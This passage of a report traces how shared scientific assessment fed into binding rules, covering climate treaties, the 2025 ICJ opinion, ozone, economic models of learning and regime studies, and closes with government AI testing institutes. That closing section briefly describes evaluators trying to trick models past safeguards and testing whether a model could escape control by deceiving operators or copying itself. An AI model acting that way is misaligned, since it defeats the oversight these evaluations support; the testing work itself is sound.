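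The negotiators sometimes had to wait for the panel. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who had succeeded Ripert, complained that the IPCC had postponed a workshop on the convention's objective from April to October, although his committee needed the results in August. Slow reviews and a requirement to include experts from developing countries made it hard for the panel to work faster. It responded with shorter special reports, and with technical papers that it could prepare in about six months from material governments had already approved. There is no sign that postponing the workshop delayed the Kyoto Protocol.

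Later IPCC reports influenced the temperature goals. In 2010 the parties cited the fourth assessment when they adopted the aim of keeping warming below 2°C, and they scheduled a review of whether 1.5°C would be better. That review and the fifth assessment, completed in 2014, informed the Paris Agreement of December 2015, whose parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C, which appeared in 2018. At Glasgow in 2021 they resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C.

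The climate parties had thus built a regular cycle of assessment and review, but without a provision for binding cuts like Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol. A new finding could lead them to lower the collective temperature goal, while each government still decided for itself what to cut.

### Which climate duties are binding

All three climate treaties contain binding duties, though their requirements differ. The Court distinguishes obligations of result, under which a state must achieve a specified outcome, from obligations of conduct, under which it must use its best efforts. A state can breach either kind. The table lists the main duties to limit emissions.

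| Treaty | Binding duties | What the treaty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, 1992 | All parties publish emission inventories and national programmes. Industrial countries also adopt policies to limit emissions. | How much each country must cut |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Listed industrial countries meet individual numerical targets, averaging 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. | Numerical cuts for developing countries, and any targets after 2020 |
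| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every party submits a national plan every five years and takes domestic measures aimed at achieving it. | The size of each country's cut |

Kyoto comes closest to the Montreal Protocol because its targets were numerical and applied to individual countries. But the parties could not tighten them without ratification. The protocol took more than seven years to enter into force. In December 2012 the parties agreed on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, but it did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended, because too few states had ratified it. The United States never ratified the protocol. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Robert Byrd, the West Virginia senator who had resisted acid-rain controls, co-sponsored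 the resolution.

The Paris Agreement gained wider participation by letting governments write their own plans. It entered into force in less than a year and had 195 parties by the time of the Court's opinion. Wider participation would not justify this approach if governments could put anything they liked in their plans, and several told the Court that the content was at their discretion.

### The 2025 advisory opinion

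The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in March 2023 what international law requires states to do about climate change. In November 2024 the judges met privately with the IPCC's chair and eight other climate scientists, which Carbon Brief's *ICJ* describes as unusual. Their opinion, delivered on 23 July 2025, was unanimous, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report* (2025). An advisory opinion is not legally binding, as *Climate justice* (2025) points out, but it interprets legal duties that are binding.

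The judges relied primarily on IPCC reports for the facts, because the participants in the case agreed that these were the best available science. Governments had approved the reports' summaries line by line. This consensus procedure made the summaries cautious, but it also made them useful as evidence, because governments were in a weak position to dispute in court what they had already approved.

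The IPCC's findings then affected the law in three ways. Customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the environment. First, the Court drew on the IPCC's reports to find that accumulated greenhouse gas emissions are causing such harm, so the duty applies to climate. Second, it held that the duty becomes more demanding as the evidence of serious harm grows. Third, states must show "due diligence", and what counts as diligent depends partly on what they know, the technology available and their resources. Foster, an international law specialist at the University of Auckland, discusses the Court's reliance on the best available science in her analysis of the opinion.

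The Court also used the science to interpret the Paris Agreement. It concluded that 1.5°C is now the parties' primary temperature goal, based on their later decisions and the agreement's requirement to act on the best available science. It rejected the argument that governments have complete discretion over their national plans. Each plan must represent the country's highest possible ambition and become more demanding every five years, and together the plans must be capable of achieving the temperature goal.

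Under this reading, new findings can change what existing duties require without another round of ratification, roughly as Article 2 allows for ozone. The resemblance is limited because an ozone adjustment gives every industrial country a figure and a date, while the Court gave no country a figure. Someone has to bring a case against a government before a court with jurisdiction, and the judges then have to decide whether that government has done enough. National and international courts have begun to take up the reasoning. The August 2026 update of *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) added later judgments that discuss this opinion and two related ones.

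The opinion is evidence that the panel's reports helped make binding regulation possible, but very late. By then the panel had been reporting for 35 years, and governments had already long since written the relevant duties into treaties. But without the reports, the judges would have had a much harder time finding facts that nearly every government accepted.

### Why ozone produced stricter rules

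The quality of the assessments explains little of the difference between ozone and climate law. Scientific uncertainty is the explanation that best fits the idea of waiting for evidence, and a published abstract of Bolin's *A history of the science and politics of climate change* refers to uncertainties that prevented earlier action. These certainly mattered for estimates of regional damage and costs. But the ozone negotiators also faced large uncertainties, and they agreed on a 50 per cent cut while the cause of the Antarctic hole was still unknown. If Agrawala is right about the state of the science in 1985, climate negotiators had enough evidence for at least a framework convention.

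The economic explanations are stronger. CFCs were useful but a small part of the economy, and a limited number of chemical companies made them. DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Such a company could replace lost CFC sales with sales of substitutes, and a worldwide rule would stop rivals from undercutting it. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and the firms and countries that sold them had no comparable replacement to sell. Agrawala accordingly attributes the faster progress on ozone to support from the United States and most other rich countries, and to the end of opposition from major industry groups, Japan and Russia.

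Ozone had cheap substitutes, few producers and costs concentrated on a handful of firms, while climate had none of these, so the two cases cannot show which factor mattered most. Even in theory, concentrated costs can make a rule easier to adopt, because governments need to win over or compensate only a few firms, or harder, because those firms have a strong incentive to organise against it. Coal and oil producers also bore concentrated costs, while consumers throughout the economy bore others.

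The ozone treaty applies the same assessment and adjustment clauses to all the chemicals it covers, so comparing them helps to isolate the role of substitutes. Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in soil, and for some crops they had no easy replacement. The parties agreed to end its use in industrial countries by 2005, but they allowed exemptions for "critical uses" and did not limit its use in quarantine treatment of goods. American growers kept receiving exemptions for about a decade. CFCs in ordinary refrigerators and spray cans disappeared much faster. This suggests that even a well-designed treaty moves slowly where substitutes are poor, though farmers also outnumber CFC manufacturers and often have more political influence.

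Manufacturers had replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the Montreal parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons by binding percentages. Governments were thus willing to accept strict limits on a greenhouse gas when a few chemical companies made it and could sell alternatives, which suggests that climate change as a subject was not the obstacle. But the Kigali agreement had both favourable economics and an established treaty behind it, so their effects cannot be separated.

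The effect of organised doubt is harder to assess because it appears in both histories. CFC manufacturers disputed the science for more than a decade before they accepted limits. On climate, Agrawala describes how American fossil-fuel lobby groups submitted identical comments on IPCC drafts through individual experts, non-governmental organisations and the official US review, which made a minority view look more widespread. Doubt may have delayed climate rules, but it also persisted because the industry it protected was so large. CFC makers largely stopped contesting the science once they had another product to sell, and oil producers had no such reason to stop. Two cases aren't enough to show how much would have changed without the lobbying if the economic stakes had been the same.

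Treaty design clearly affected the pace of regulation once governments were willing to act. Without Article 2, the Copenhagen phase-out would have needed ratification by each party, and some would probably have been late or refused. It is much less clear that the same clause would have worked for climate. The 1992 convention had no numerical limits to adjust, and governments that expected high costs would have been reluctant to let a majority impose them. The climate conference has never agreed on a voting rule for its decisions. Governments accepted majority adjustments for ozone partly because they expected the costs to be manageable, so favourable conditions helped produce the clause, which then helped bring about stricter limits.

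## What models and comparative studies concluded, 1974 to 2025

Nobody can observe how acid rain policy would have developed without EMEP, or climate policy without the IPCC. Economists can approximate that comparison in models where they choose whether and when countries learn. Political scientists have instead compared many treaties to see what the effective ones have in common.

### The value of waiting

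The economic case for waiting began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered whether to develop a piece of land when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth in its natural state. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later. If the owner expects to learn more, preservation has a value beyond its expected benefits, because it keeps the choice open.

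Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value, which an OECD guide defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road through public forests around Paris. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk will choose the irreversible option too often if they replace uncertain values with their averages.

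The same reasoning can favour either waiting or acting. If a rule would make firms scrap factories or buy equipment with only one use, its costs are hard to recover, so information that arrives before the decision is worth more. If the harm is permanent, as when a species dies out, leaving the activity unregulated is the irreversible choice. Information that arrives after the damage is worth less, and the prospect of learning favours an early rule that the government can relax later. Many problems, including climate change, have both features. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, point to the slow decline of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and to long-lived investments in equipment that emits them or reduces emissions.

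In an invented example, a rule costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 40 that has a probability of 0.3. Never acting has an expected cost of 12, compared with 10 for acting now. If the government instead waits for an evaluation and the danger is real, a quarter of the harm happens in the meantime, and a late rule can prevent only the remaining 30. The evaluation misses 30 per cent of real dangers but, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. An adverse finding leads to a rule with probability *r*.

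A late rule prevents 30 in harm and costs 10, for a net benefit of 20. The government gains this only if the danger is real, the evaluation detects it, and a rule follows. The probability of all three is 0.3 × 0.7 × *r*, or 0.21*r*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 12 − 4.2*r*, which is lower than the cost of acting now only if *r* is greater than about 0.48.

If the government always acts on an adverse finding, waiting has an expected loss of 7.8 and is the best choice. If it acts only three times in ten (*r* = 0.3), the loss rises to 10.74, and the government should have regulated at the start. That would still be true with an evaluation that missed nothing, which would reduce the loss only to 10.2. Doubling *r* to 0.6 with the original, imperfect evaluation would reduce it to 9.48. The programme's value therefore depends heavily on how likely the government is to act on adverse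 findings, and a trigger can raise that likelihood at much less expense than another decade of research.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected cost of waiting | *r* needed to beat acting now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | 12 − 4.2*r* | 0.48 |
| Evaluation misses no real danger | 12 − 6*r* | 0.33 |
| Evaluation also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases | 12 − 3.5*r* | 0.57 |
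| Half the harm happens during the wait | 12 − 2.1*r* | 0.95 |

These figures assume that the cost of a rule cannot be recovered once the government has imposed it. Suppose instead that the government could act now, repeal the rule if the evaluation found no danger, and recover 6 of the 10. With probability 0.21, the evaluation confirms the danger and the rule stays, at a cost of 10. With probability 0.7, there is no danger and the government repeals the rule, at a cost of 4. With probability 0.09, the evaluation misses a real danger, so the government repeals the rule by mistake and suffers the remaining harm, at a total cost of 34. The expected cost is 7.96, and waiting has a lower expected cost only if *r* is above 0.96. This result also assumes that the government acts on the evaluation's findings, because a government that never repeals a needless rule still bears the full cost of 10.

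Comparing waiting with the wrong alternative can overstate its benefit. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning after deciding to preserve from the net value of preserving when one expects to learn. In the original example with *r* equal to 1, learning saves 4.2 for a government that is going to wait anyway, but waiting saves only 2.2 compared with acting now.

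Sometimes opponents can block any rule today. The alternative to the programme is then doing nothing, which costs 12, and any *r* above zero makes the evaluation worthwhile before counting its own cost. Supporters and critics of a programme may therefore agree about the science and about *r* but disagree about whether a rule was possible at the start. In the American acid-rain case, Reagan's opposition made both an early rule and a response to adverse findings unlikely.

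Economists who applied these ideas to climate change got mixed results. Kolstad and Ulph describe two studies from the 1990s in which the prospect of learning justified slightly weaker current limits on emissions. The case for early cuts is also weaker if people can adapt to a warmer climate and adjust that adaptation later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the tendency to avoid irreversible choices holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

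Seventeen researchers concluded in *Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) that the prospect of learning more did not support postponing emission cuts. Some of them had previously found that learning could justify slightly weaker limits. The two positions are compatible, because a government can make somewhat smaller cuts today without postponing them altogether.

### Learning when several countries must agree

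A single decision-maker can always ignore information, so having it can do no harm, apart from what it took to obtain. But information can harm a group of countries, because each one may respond in a way that hurts the others.

Scholars had long disagreed about whether uncertainty helps or hinders a treaty. Kolstad and Ulph cite the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that countries agree more easily before they know which of them will win or lose. They also cite the economist Richard Cooper, who thought countries would agree only after settling most of the uncertainty. Cooper's example was public health. European governments argued about quarantine against cholera from 1851, but agreed on little of lasting effect until the 1890s, after scientists had identified the bacterium that causes it.

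In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) formalised Young's intuition with a model of three countries that decide whether to join an agreement and then choose how much to pollute. The total benefit is known, but its distribution is not, and at first each country expects the same share. If the countries negotiate before learning their shares, all three join. If they learn their shares first, an agreement among all three is never stable, and either two cooperate or none do. Na and Shin conclude that better scientific information may have negative social value.

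A simpler example, which leaves out the temptation to free-ride, shows why countries might be reluctant. Suppose a treaty costs each of three countries 10 and brings them 36 in total. Before the research, each expects a benefit of 12 and is willing to sign. The research then shows that the benefits will be 24, 8 and 4. Two countries now expect to lose, although the total benefit is the same. The country that gains 14 could compensate the others for their combined loss of 8, but it would have to agree to do so.

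The result also depends on there being only three countries. Kolstad and Ulph point out that, with the kind of emissions choice Na and Shin assumed, no more than three countries will join an agreement, however many there are. A model with three countries can therefore show full participation, even though only three would join if there were a hundred. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended the model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

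Kolstad and Ulph used a different model, in which pollution harms all countries equally but the size of the harm is uncertain. Each country either abates or pollutes, and polluting gives it a benefit of 1. Each unit of pollution does damage γ to every country. Because γ is less than 1, a country acting alone always pollutes. But the total damage from each unit across all countries exceeds 1, so they would all be better off if everyone abated.

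A group of *n* members, acting in their joint interest, will abate if the damage one unit of pollution does to all of them, *n*γ, is at least 1. The stable group size is the smallest *n* that meets this condition. Any member of a larger group could leave, resume polluting and rely on the rest to continue abating, but at the stable size one departure makes the others stop, so everyone has a reason to stay. Greater damage therefore leads to smaller agreements, because fewer members are needed to make abatement worthwhile.

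In an example with ten countries, the damage parameter γ is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55. If the countries act without learning its value, they use the average, 0.35, and three join the agreement. If they learn it first, seven join when damage is low but only two when it is high. Kolstad and Ulph also consider a third case, in which countries join before they learn and choose their emissions afterwards.

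| When the countries learn the true damage | Members if damage is low | Members if damage is high | Expected world loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After all decisions | 3 | 3 | 17.5 |
| Before deciding whether to join | 7 | 2 | 18.75 |
| After joining but before choosing emissions | 2 | 2 | 20.5 |

Without an agreement, the expected loss would be 25. Learning before joining raises average membership from 3 to 4.5 but makes the outcome slightly worse, because fewer countries join when the damage is greatest. The number of countries that sign a treaty can therefore be a misleading measure of its success.

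The third case does worst, and it most resembles a framework convention with a shared evaluation programme. Countries commit to membership, wait for the findings and then decide what to cut. In the model, only two countries join, because a third could leave knowing that the other two would still abate if the damage turned out to be high. If low damage is sufficiently likely (a probability of at least 0.9 in this example), there is also a second stable agreement, with more members and a better outcome than without learning.

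This pessimistic conclusion depends on several assumptions. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, countries can only pollute fully or not at all, so members cannot respond to bad news with deeper cuts the way the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. The model also has no payments between countries and no penalties for staying out. Kolstad and Ulph call their analysis "extremely simple" and mention an early attempt to test it in an empirical climate model, which gave limited support to the result for learning before joining.

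Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, re-examined the claim that a "veil of uncertainty" helps countries agree. They extended the earlier analysis to more countries and different kinds of uncertainty, and proposed a system of payments that could make learning less harmful or even beneficial. Payments matter most when learning reveals unequal gains, as in the treaty worth 36. They are less able to stop free-riding among countries that all suffer equally.

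One practical lesson from the models is that a government has less reason to object to a rule for turning findings into obligations before the findings arrive, because it does not yet know whether they will put it at a disadvantage. EMEP's members agreed in advance on a formula for sharing the cost of monitoring, but not on one for sharing emission cuts.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

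Scientists sometimes try to find a threshold beyond which damage becomes sudden or catastrophic. Knowing the threshold could make cooperation much easier. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when avoiding a threshold is clearly worth the cost, the threat of catastrophe in effect enforces the agreement. If countries together do just enough to avoid crossing it, any country that fails to do its part will bring disaster on all of them, including itself.

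If countries know where the threshold is, game theorists would describe the situation as a coordination game, in which each country wants to contribute as long as the others do. If nobody knows where it is, one country's shortfall raises the risk only a little. The situation can then become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by contributing less, although all would do better if everyone contributed.

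In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They put the students in groups of ten and told them nothing about climate change. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emission cuts, and a separate €20 to cover possible losses. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, or €0.50 in total. The €0.10 chips therefore earned the group more than they cost but lost the buyer money, and the €1 chips were worth buying only to avoid the catastrophe.

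In the basic version, every player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. The players first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. They saw one another's proposals and pledges before deciding separately how many chips to buy. Ten groups played each of the four versions, after five practice rounds. In the uncertain versions, a computerised spinning wheel picked the loss, the threshold or both after the players had decided.

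| Version | Loss per player | Chips needed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything known | €15 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | €10 to €20 | 150 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | €15 | 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold made failure very likely. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of success, and the other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of failing. These players cared about the danger, since they proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold, but most contributed less than they had pledged. In the two versions with a known threshold, 98 per cent of players contributed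 at least as much as they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), examined how much uncertainty the players could tolerate. Their theory gives a precise limit. Suppose everyone else buys enough for the group to reach the top of the possible range. A player who buys one expensive chip fewer saves €1 but forgoes the €0.05 it would have returned, a net saving of €0.95. If the range is ten chips wide, the missing chip adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player does better to buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, so the player does better to keep the money. The saving and the expected loss are equal when the range is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

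They compared five ranges with the same average, again with ten groups of ten for each.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least their pledge |
|---|---:|---:|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to succeed had at least a 30 per cent chance of success. With a range of 140 to 160, no group bought enough chips to avoid the loss. The results for the first and last versions match those of the 2012 experiment, so they probably come from the same sessions and are not an independent replication.

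A research programme may therefore make progress for a long time with no visible effect. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would have removed 80 per cent of the uncertainty without saving a single group in the experiment, but narrowing it further to 10 would have made a large difference. Governments that expect cooperation to improve in proportion to knowledge could give up too early, or keep paying for research that will never be precise enough.

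The dividing line also depends on costs. If the expensive chips had cost €0.60, the line would have been at about 27 chips, and in theory groups facing a range of 140 to 160 could have cooperated. Research into cheaper ways of cutting emissions may therefore help a treaty more than further measurement of the danger. This fits the history of ozone, where governments accepted large cuts without knowing a precise threshold but expected substitutes to become available.

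Real governments would receive better evidence after the game had started. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a better estimate.

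Contributions rose significantly when a warning narrowed the threshold's possible range to between $108 and $132, but not when it narrowed the range to between $84 and $156. The average chance of avoiding the loss was 61 per cent with the narrower range, compared with 42 per cent without any warning and 90 per cent when players knew the threshold from the start. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 61 and 42 per cent could easily be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range reached $132, the amount that guaranteed they would avoid the loss. That required $22 from each player, but most groups aimed for only about $120, or $20 each.

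The experiments are better evidence about incentives than about how any particular treaty will turn out, because students playing for a few euros are a poor substitute for governments. The players were equally rich, faced the same risk, could not punish or pay one another, and did not answer to an industry or a legislature. In the experiments, only the threat of crossing a natural threshold enforced cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that treaty designers can add their own enforcement, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty. If the loss of trade outweighs the gain from free-riding, countries want to join as long as others do, even if scientists never find a threshold.

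### Expert networks and the Mediterranean

The models treat a government as a single player that understands a finding as soon as it arrives. In practice, someone has to explain the finding to ministers and persuade them to act. The political scientist Peter Haas studied the people who do this. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Uncertain governments turn to such a network for advice, and it gains lasting influence when its members obtain official posts.

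Haas's best-known case was the Mediterranean, where the Barcelona Convention had at first required monitoring but no cuts in pollution. In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), he traced how UNEP drew marine scientists from around the sea into joint research and supported their laboratories. Some of them became advisers or officials in new environment ministries. Algeria, for example, had seen pollution control as a threat to its industrial development but later supported it. In 1980 the Mediterranean governments signed a protocol on pollution from land, and Haas found that the countries where the network of scientists was strongest did most to comply.

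This is good evidence of how an enabling effect could work, because Haas tracked experts as they moved into government and compared countries within the same programme. It is weaker evidence of how often the effect occurs. Countries that already cared about pollution may have been more willing to appoint environmental scientists, and Haas chose the Mediterranean partly because cooperation there was striking. His 1992 collection included a less encouraging example, whaling. Scientists had little influence while the industry was overhunting, and campaigners later secured a general ban that many of the scientists had not recommended.

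### Comparing many treaties

To find out whether such cases are typical, researchers have coded many environmental regimes on common scales. A regime here is a set of international rules and institutions for a particular problem, usually built around a treaty. In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and their colleagues studied 14 regimes and divided many of them into phases or parts, for a total of 37 cases.

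The team judged each case by how much the parties' behaviour had improved compared with what would have happened without the regime, and by how close the result came to the best technical solution. They also coded how far the parties' interests conflicted (how "malign" the problem was), how well the parties understood the problem, and how much capacity they had to solve it. Most regimes brought some improvement, but few came close to the technical ideal. The hardest problems combined conflicting interests with poor knowledge.

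That result gives shared evaluation a plausible role, since it can improve knowledge even where it cannot change interests. Miles and colleagues rated the ozone treaties as effective and Europe's air-pollution convention as mixed. But they placed the Mediterranean programme among the least effective in their set, although Haas had presented it as a success. Haas asked whether governments had learned and changed their policies, while Miles and colleagues also asked whether those changes had gone far towards solving the problem. A programme can therefore produce a binding rule, and even improve compliance with it, without much improvement in the sea.

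A second group, Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn, built a larger database of 23 regimes, which they described in *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006). They asked experts on each regime to answer a long, standard questionnaire, and usually two experts coded the same regime independently. Comparing their answers shows where specialists disagree, which a single case study tends to hide.

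Breitmeier, Underdal and Young then compared the two datasets in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2011). They concluded that regimes make a difference, and they examined knowledge of the problem alongside the distribution of power, the decision rules, the depth of the obligations, and the roles of governments that push for action or hold it back. They used ordinary statistics to estimate the influence of each factor, and qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions that go together with success. For example, good knowledge might help only when a powerful country also wants a rule.

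Analysing combinations of conditions suits the subject better than estimating a single average effect, but it requires many cases. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the first dataset has only 37 cases. Some combinations will therefore have one example or none, and recoding a single case can change the result. The cases are also not fully independent, because successive phases of one regime share a history and some regimes appear in both datasets.

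The coding also depends on judgement. Experts assign a number to how governments would have behaved without a treaty, which nobody can observe. Two experts who have read the same histories may agree and both be wrong. Specialists in a regime may also be inclined to think that it mattered.

The most serious gap for the question of delay is that both datasets include only regimes that exist. If governments studied a problem for 20 years and never created a regime, the case would be missing, although it might be the clearest example of deferral. The datasets are therefore better suited to studying what makes an existing regime work than whether evaluation slowed the creation of one. They also record how good the available knowledge was, but good knowledge can come from a shared programme, national research or an accident that nobody could ignore.

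### When assessments influence policy

Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and their colleagues studied assessments more directly in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), which grew out of a long project at Harvard University. It compares cases ranging from climate and air pollution to toxic chemicals and seasonal forecasts for farmers. The contributors interviewed scientists and users, and traced what happened to the findings. They found that influence varied widely, that many assessments had little direct effect on policy, and that the process of producing an assessment often mattered as much as the report.

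Three qualities helped explain the difference. An assessment had to be relevant to a decision its users faced, credible in its methods and evidence, and legitimate, meaning that users thought the process was fair and open to their concerns. Each audience judges these qualities for itself. A chapter on India, for example, describes how officials and experts there could doubt the fairness of climate assessments that scientists in rich countries respected, partly because few Indians had taken part.

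Improving one quality of an assessment can damage another. Involving more governments may make it more legitimate, but it takes longer, and the findings may arrive after the decision. Keeping officials away from the scientists may protect credibility, but the scientists may then answer questions the officials did not ask. This happened with the American acid-rain programme's model of where pollution travels. The IPCC's line-by-line approval made its assessments more legitimate but less clear.

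Relevance, credibility and legitimacy are more useful for designing a programme than for proving its effect. The researchers chose their cases for variety rather than at random, and they had to judge these qualities largely from what users said and did. A minister who accepts a report may call it credible because its conclusions are convenient, and one who rejects it may complain about the process because they are inconvenient. To avoid this circularity, a researcher would need to measure what users thought of an assessment before they knew how its conclusions would affect them. Influence on policy is also a broader outcome than a binding rule, since it includes changes in how people describe a problem and whom they invite to discuss it.

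Downs and colleagues warned that states tend to sign what they already meant to do, and their warning applies to all these comparisons. Governments may also be more willing to fund joint research on problems they expect to be able to solve. Good knowledge and effective regimes would then appear together even if the knowledge had contributed little. Asking experts to imagine the world without the regime helps only if they know what governments had intended. Statistical studies of a single treaty, like those of Europe's sulphur protocols, have better data on earlier trends, but they cannot isolate what the shared measurements contributed either. To do that, a researcher would need to compare similar problems with similar costs, some with a joint programme and some without, including problems for which no treaty followed.

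## AI testing institutes set up before laws, 2023 to 2025

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, the EU and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed on a plan for governments to test frontier AI models.

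The group consisted of the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments intended to ensure that outsiders evaluated frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for threats to national security, public safety and society. They also intended to invest in testing staff and research, share results with other countries where a model would be released, and develop common standards "in due course".

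None of this was binding. The governments kept the right to decide when sharing results was safe and appropriate. A developer that withheld a model would break no law, and no government had to act on a worrying test result. Most of them postponed binding rules. Six months after the summit, *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, named only the EU and China as notable exceptions.

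### Why Britain tested first

Britain's prime minister had explained the policy a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He pointed out that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, and said that they should not mark their own homework. But he did not want to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His government would instead learn to evaluate the models itself. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, which now became the AI Safety Institute.

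Sunak's second reason, which he called a point of principle, was that his government would always presume in favour of encouraging innovation. Better testing could eventually answer his first concern by improving officials' understanding of AI, but it could not answer the second. It is therefore hard to say how much evidence would have persuaded his government to legislate. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023) the same day, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to making regulation wait until people understood the technology.

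In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the new body was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It would depend on companies for access, and its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests. The results would inform Britain's regulatory framework at some later point, but ministers named no finding that would oblige them to propose a law. Congress had also not specified which findings would require legislation when it set up the American acid-rain programme in 1980.

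Other governments followed Britain's example. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) counted seven more institutes by November 2025, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. A study of the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, found that all were technical government bodies with a mandate for AI safety and no regulatory powers, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

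### What happens in a test

The British institute initially chose four areas to evaluate: whether a model could help someone do harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon; how it might affect society, for example through biased or manipulative answers; how well its safeguards resist attack; and whether it could escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

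They then turn the question into tasks. To see whether a model could help a criminal break into a network, they might build a practice network with known weaknesses and ask the model to get in. To test a safeguard, they try to trick the model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse. They usually work through an interface that lets them send prompts and receive answers but not see the model's training data.

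A model may do badly on a test because the evaluators used it badly, so they rewrite prompts, adjust settings and supply software tools to bring out its best performance. This is called elicitation. They then score the answers and read transcripts of the attempts to check, for example, that a crashed program did not cause an apparent failure.

These choices can greatly change the result. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 20 per cent of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. One laboratory could therefore correctly report 20 per cent, the success rate for a single attempt, while another correctly reported 89 per cent for the same model. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

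A model's failures are harder to interpret than its successes. If it completes a dangerous task once, the evaluators know that it can. If it fails 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.94⁵⁰ is just under 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about 60 times. This limit applies only to the same task under the same conditions, and better prompts or tools might raise the success rate.

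When ministers founded the institute, they warned that evaluations might not reveal everything a model could do or show that its safeguards worked. They hoped for an early warning of the most serious risks, and said the aim was not to designate any system as "safe".

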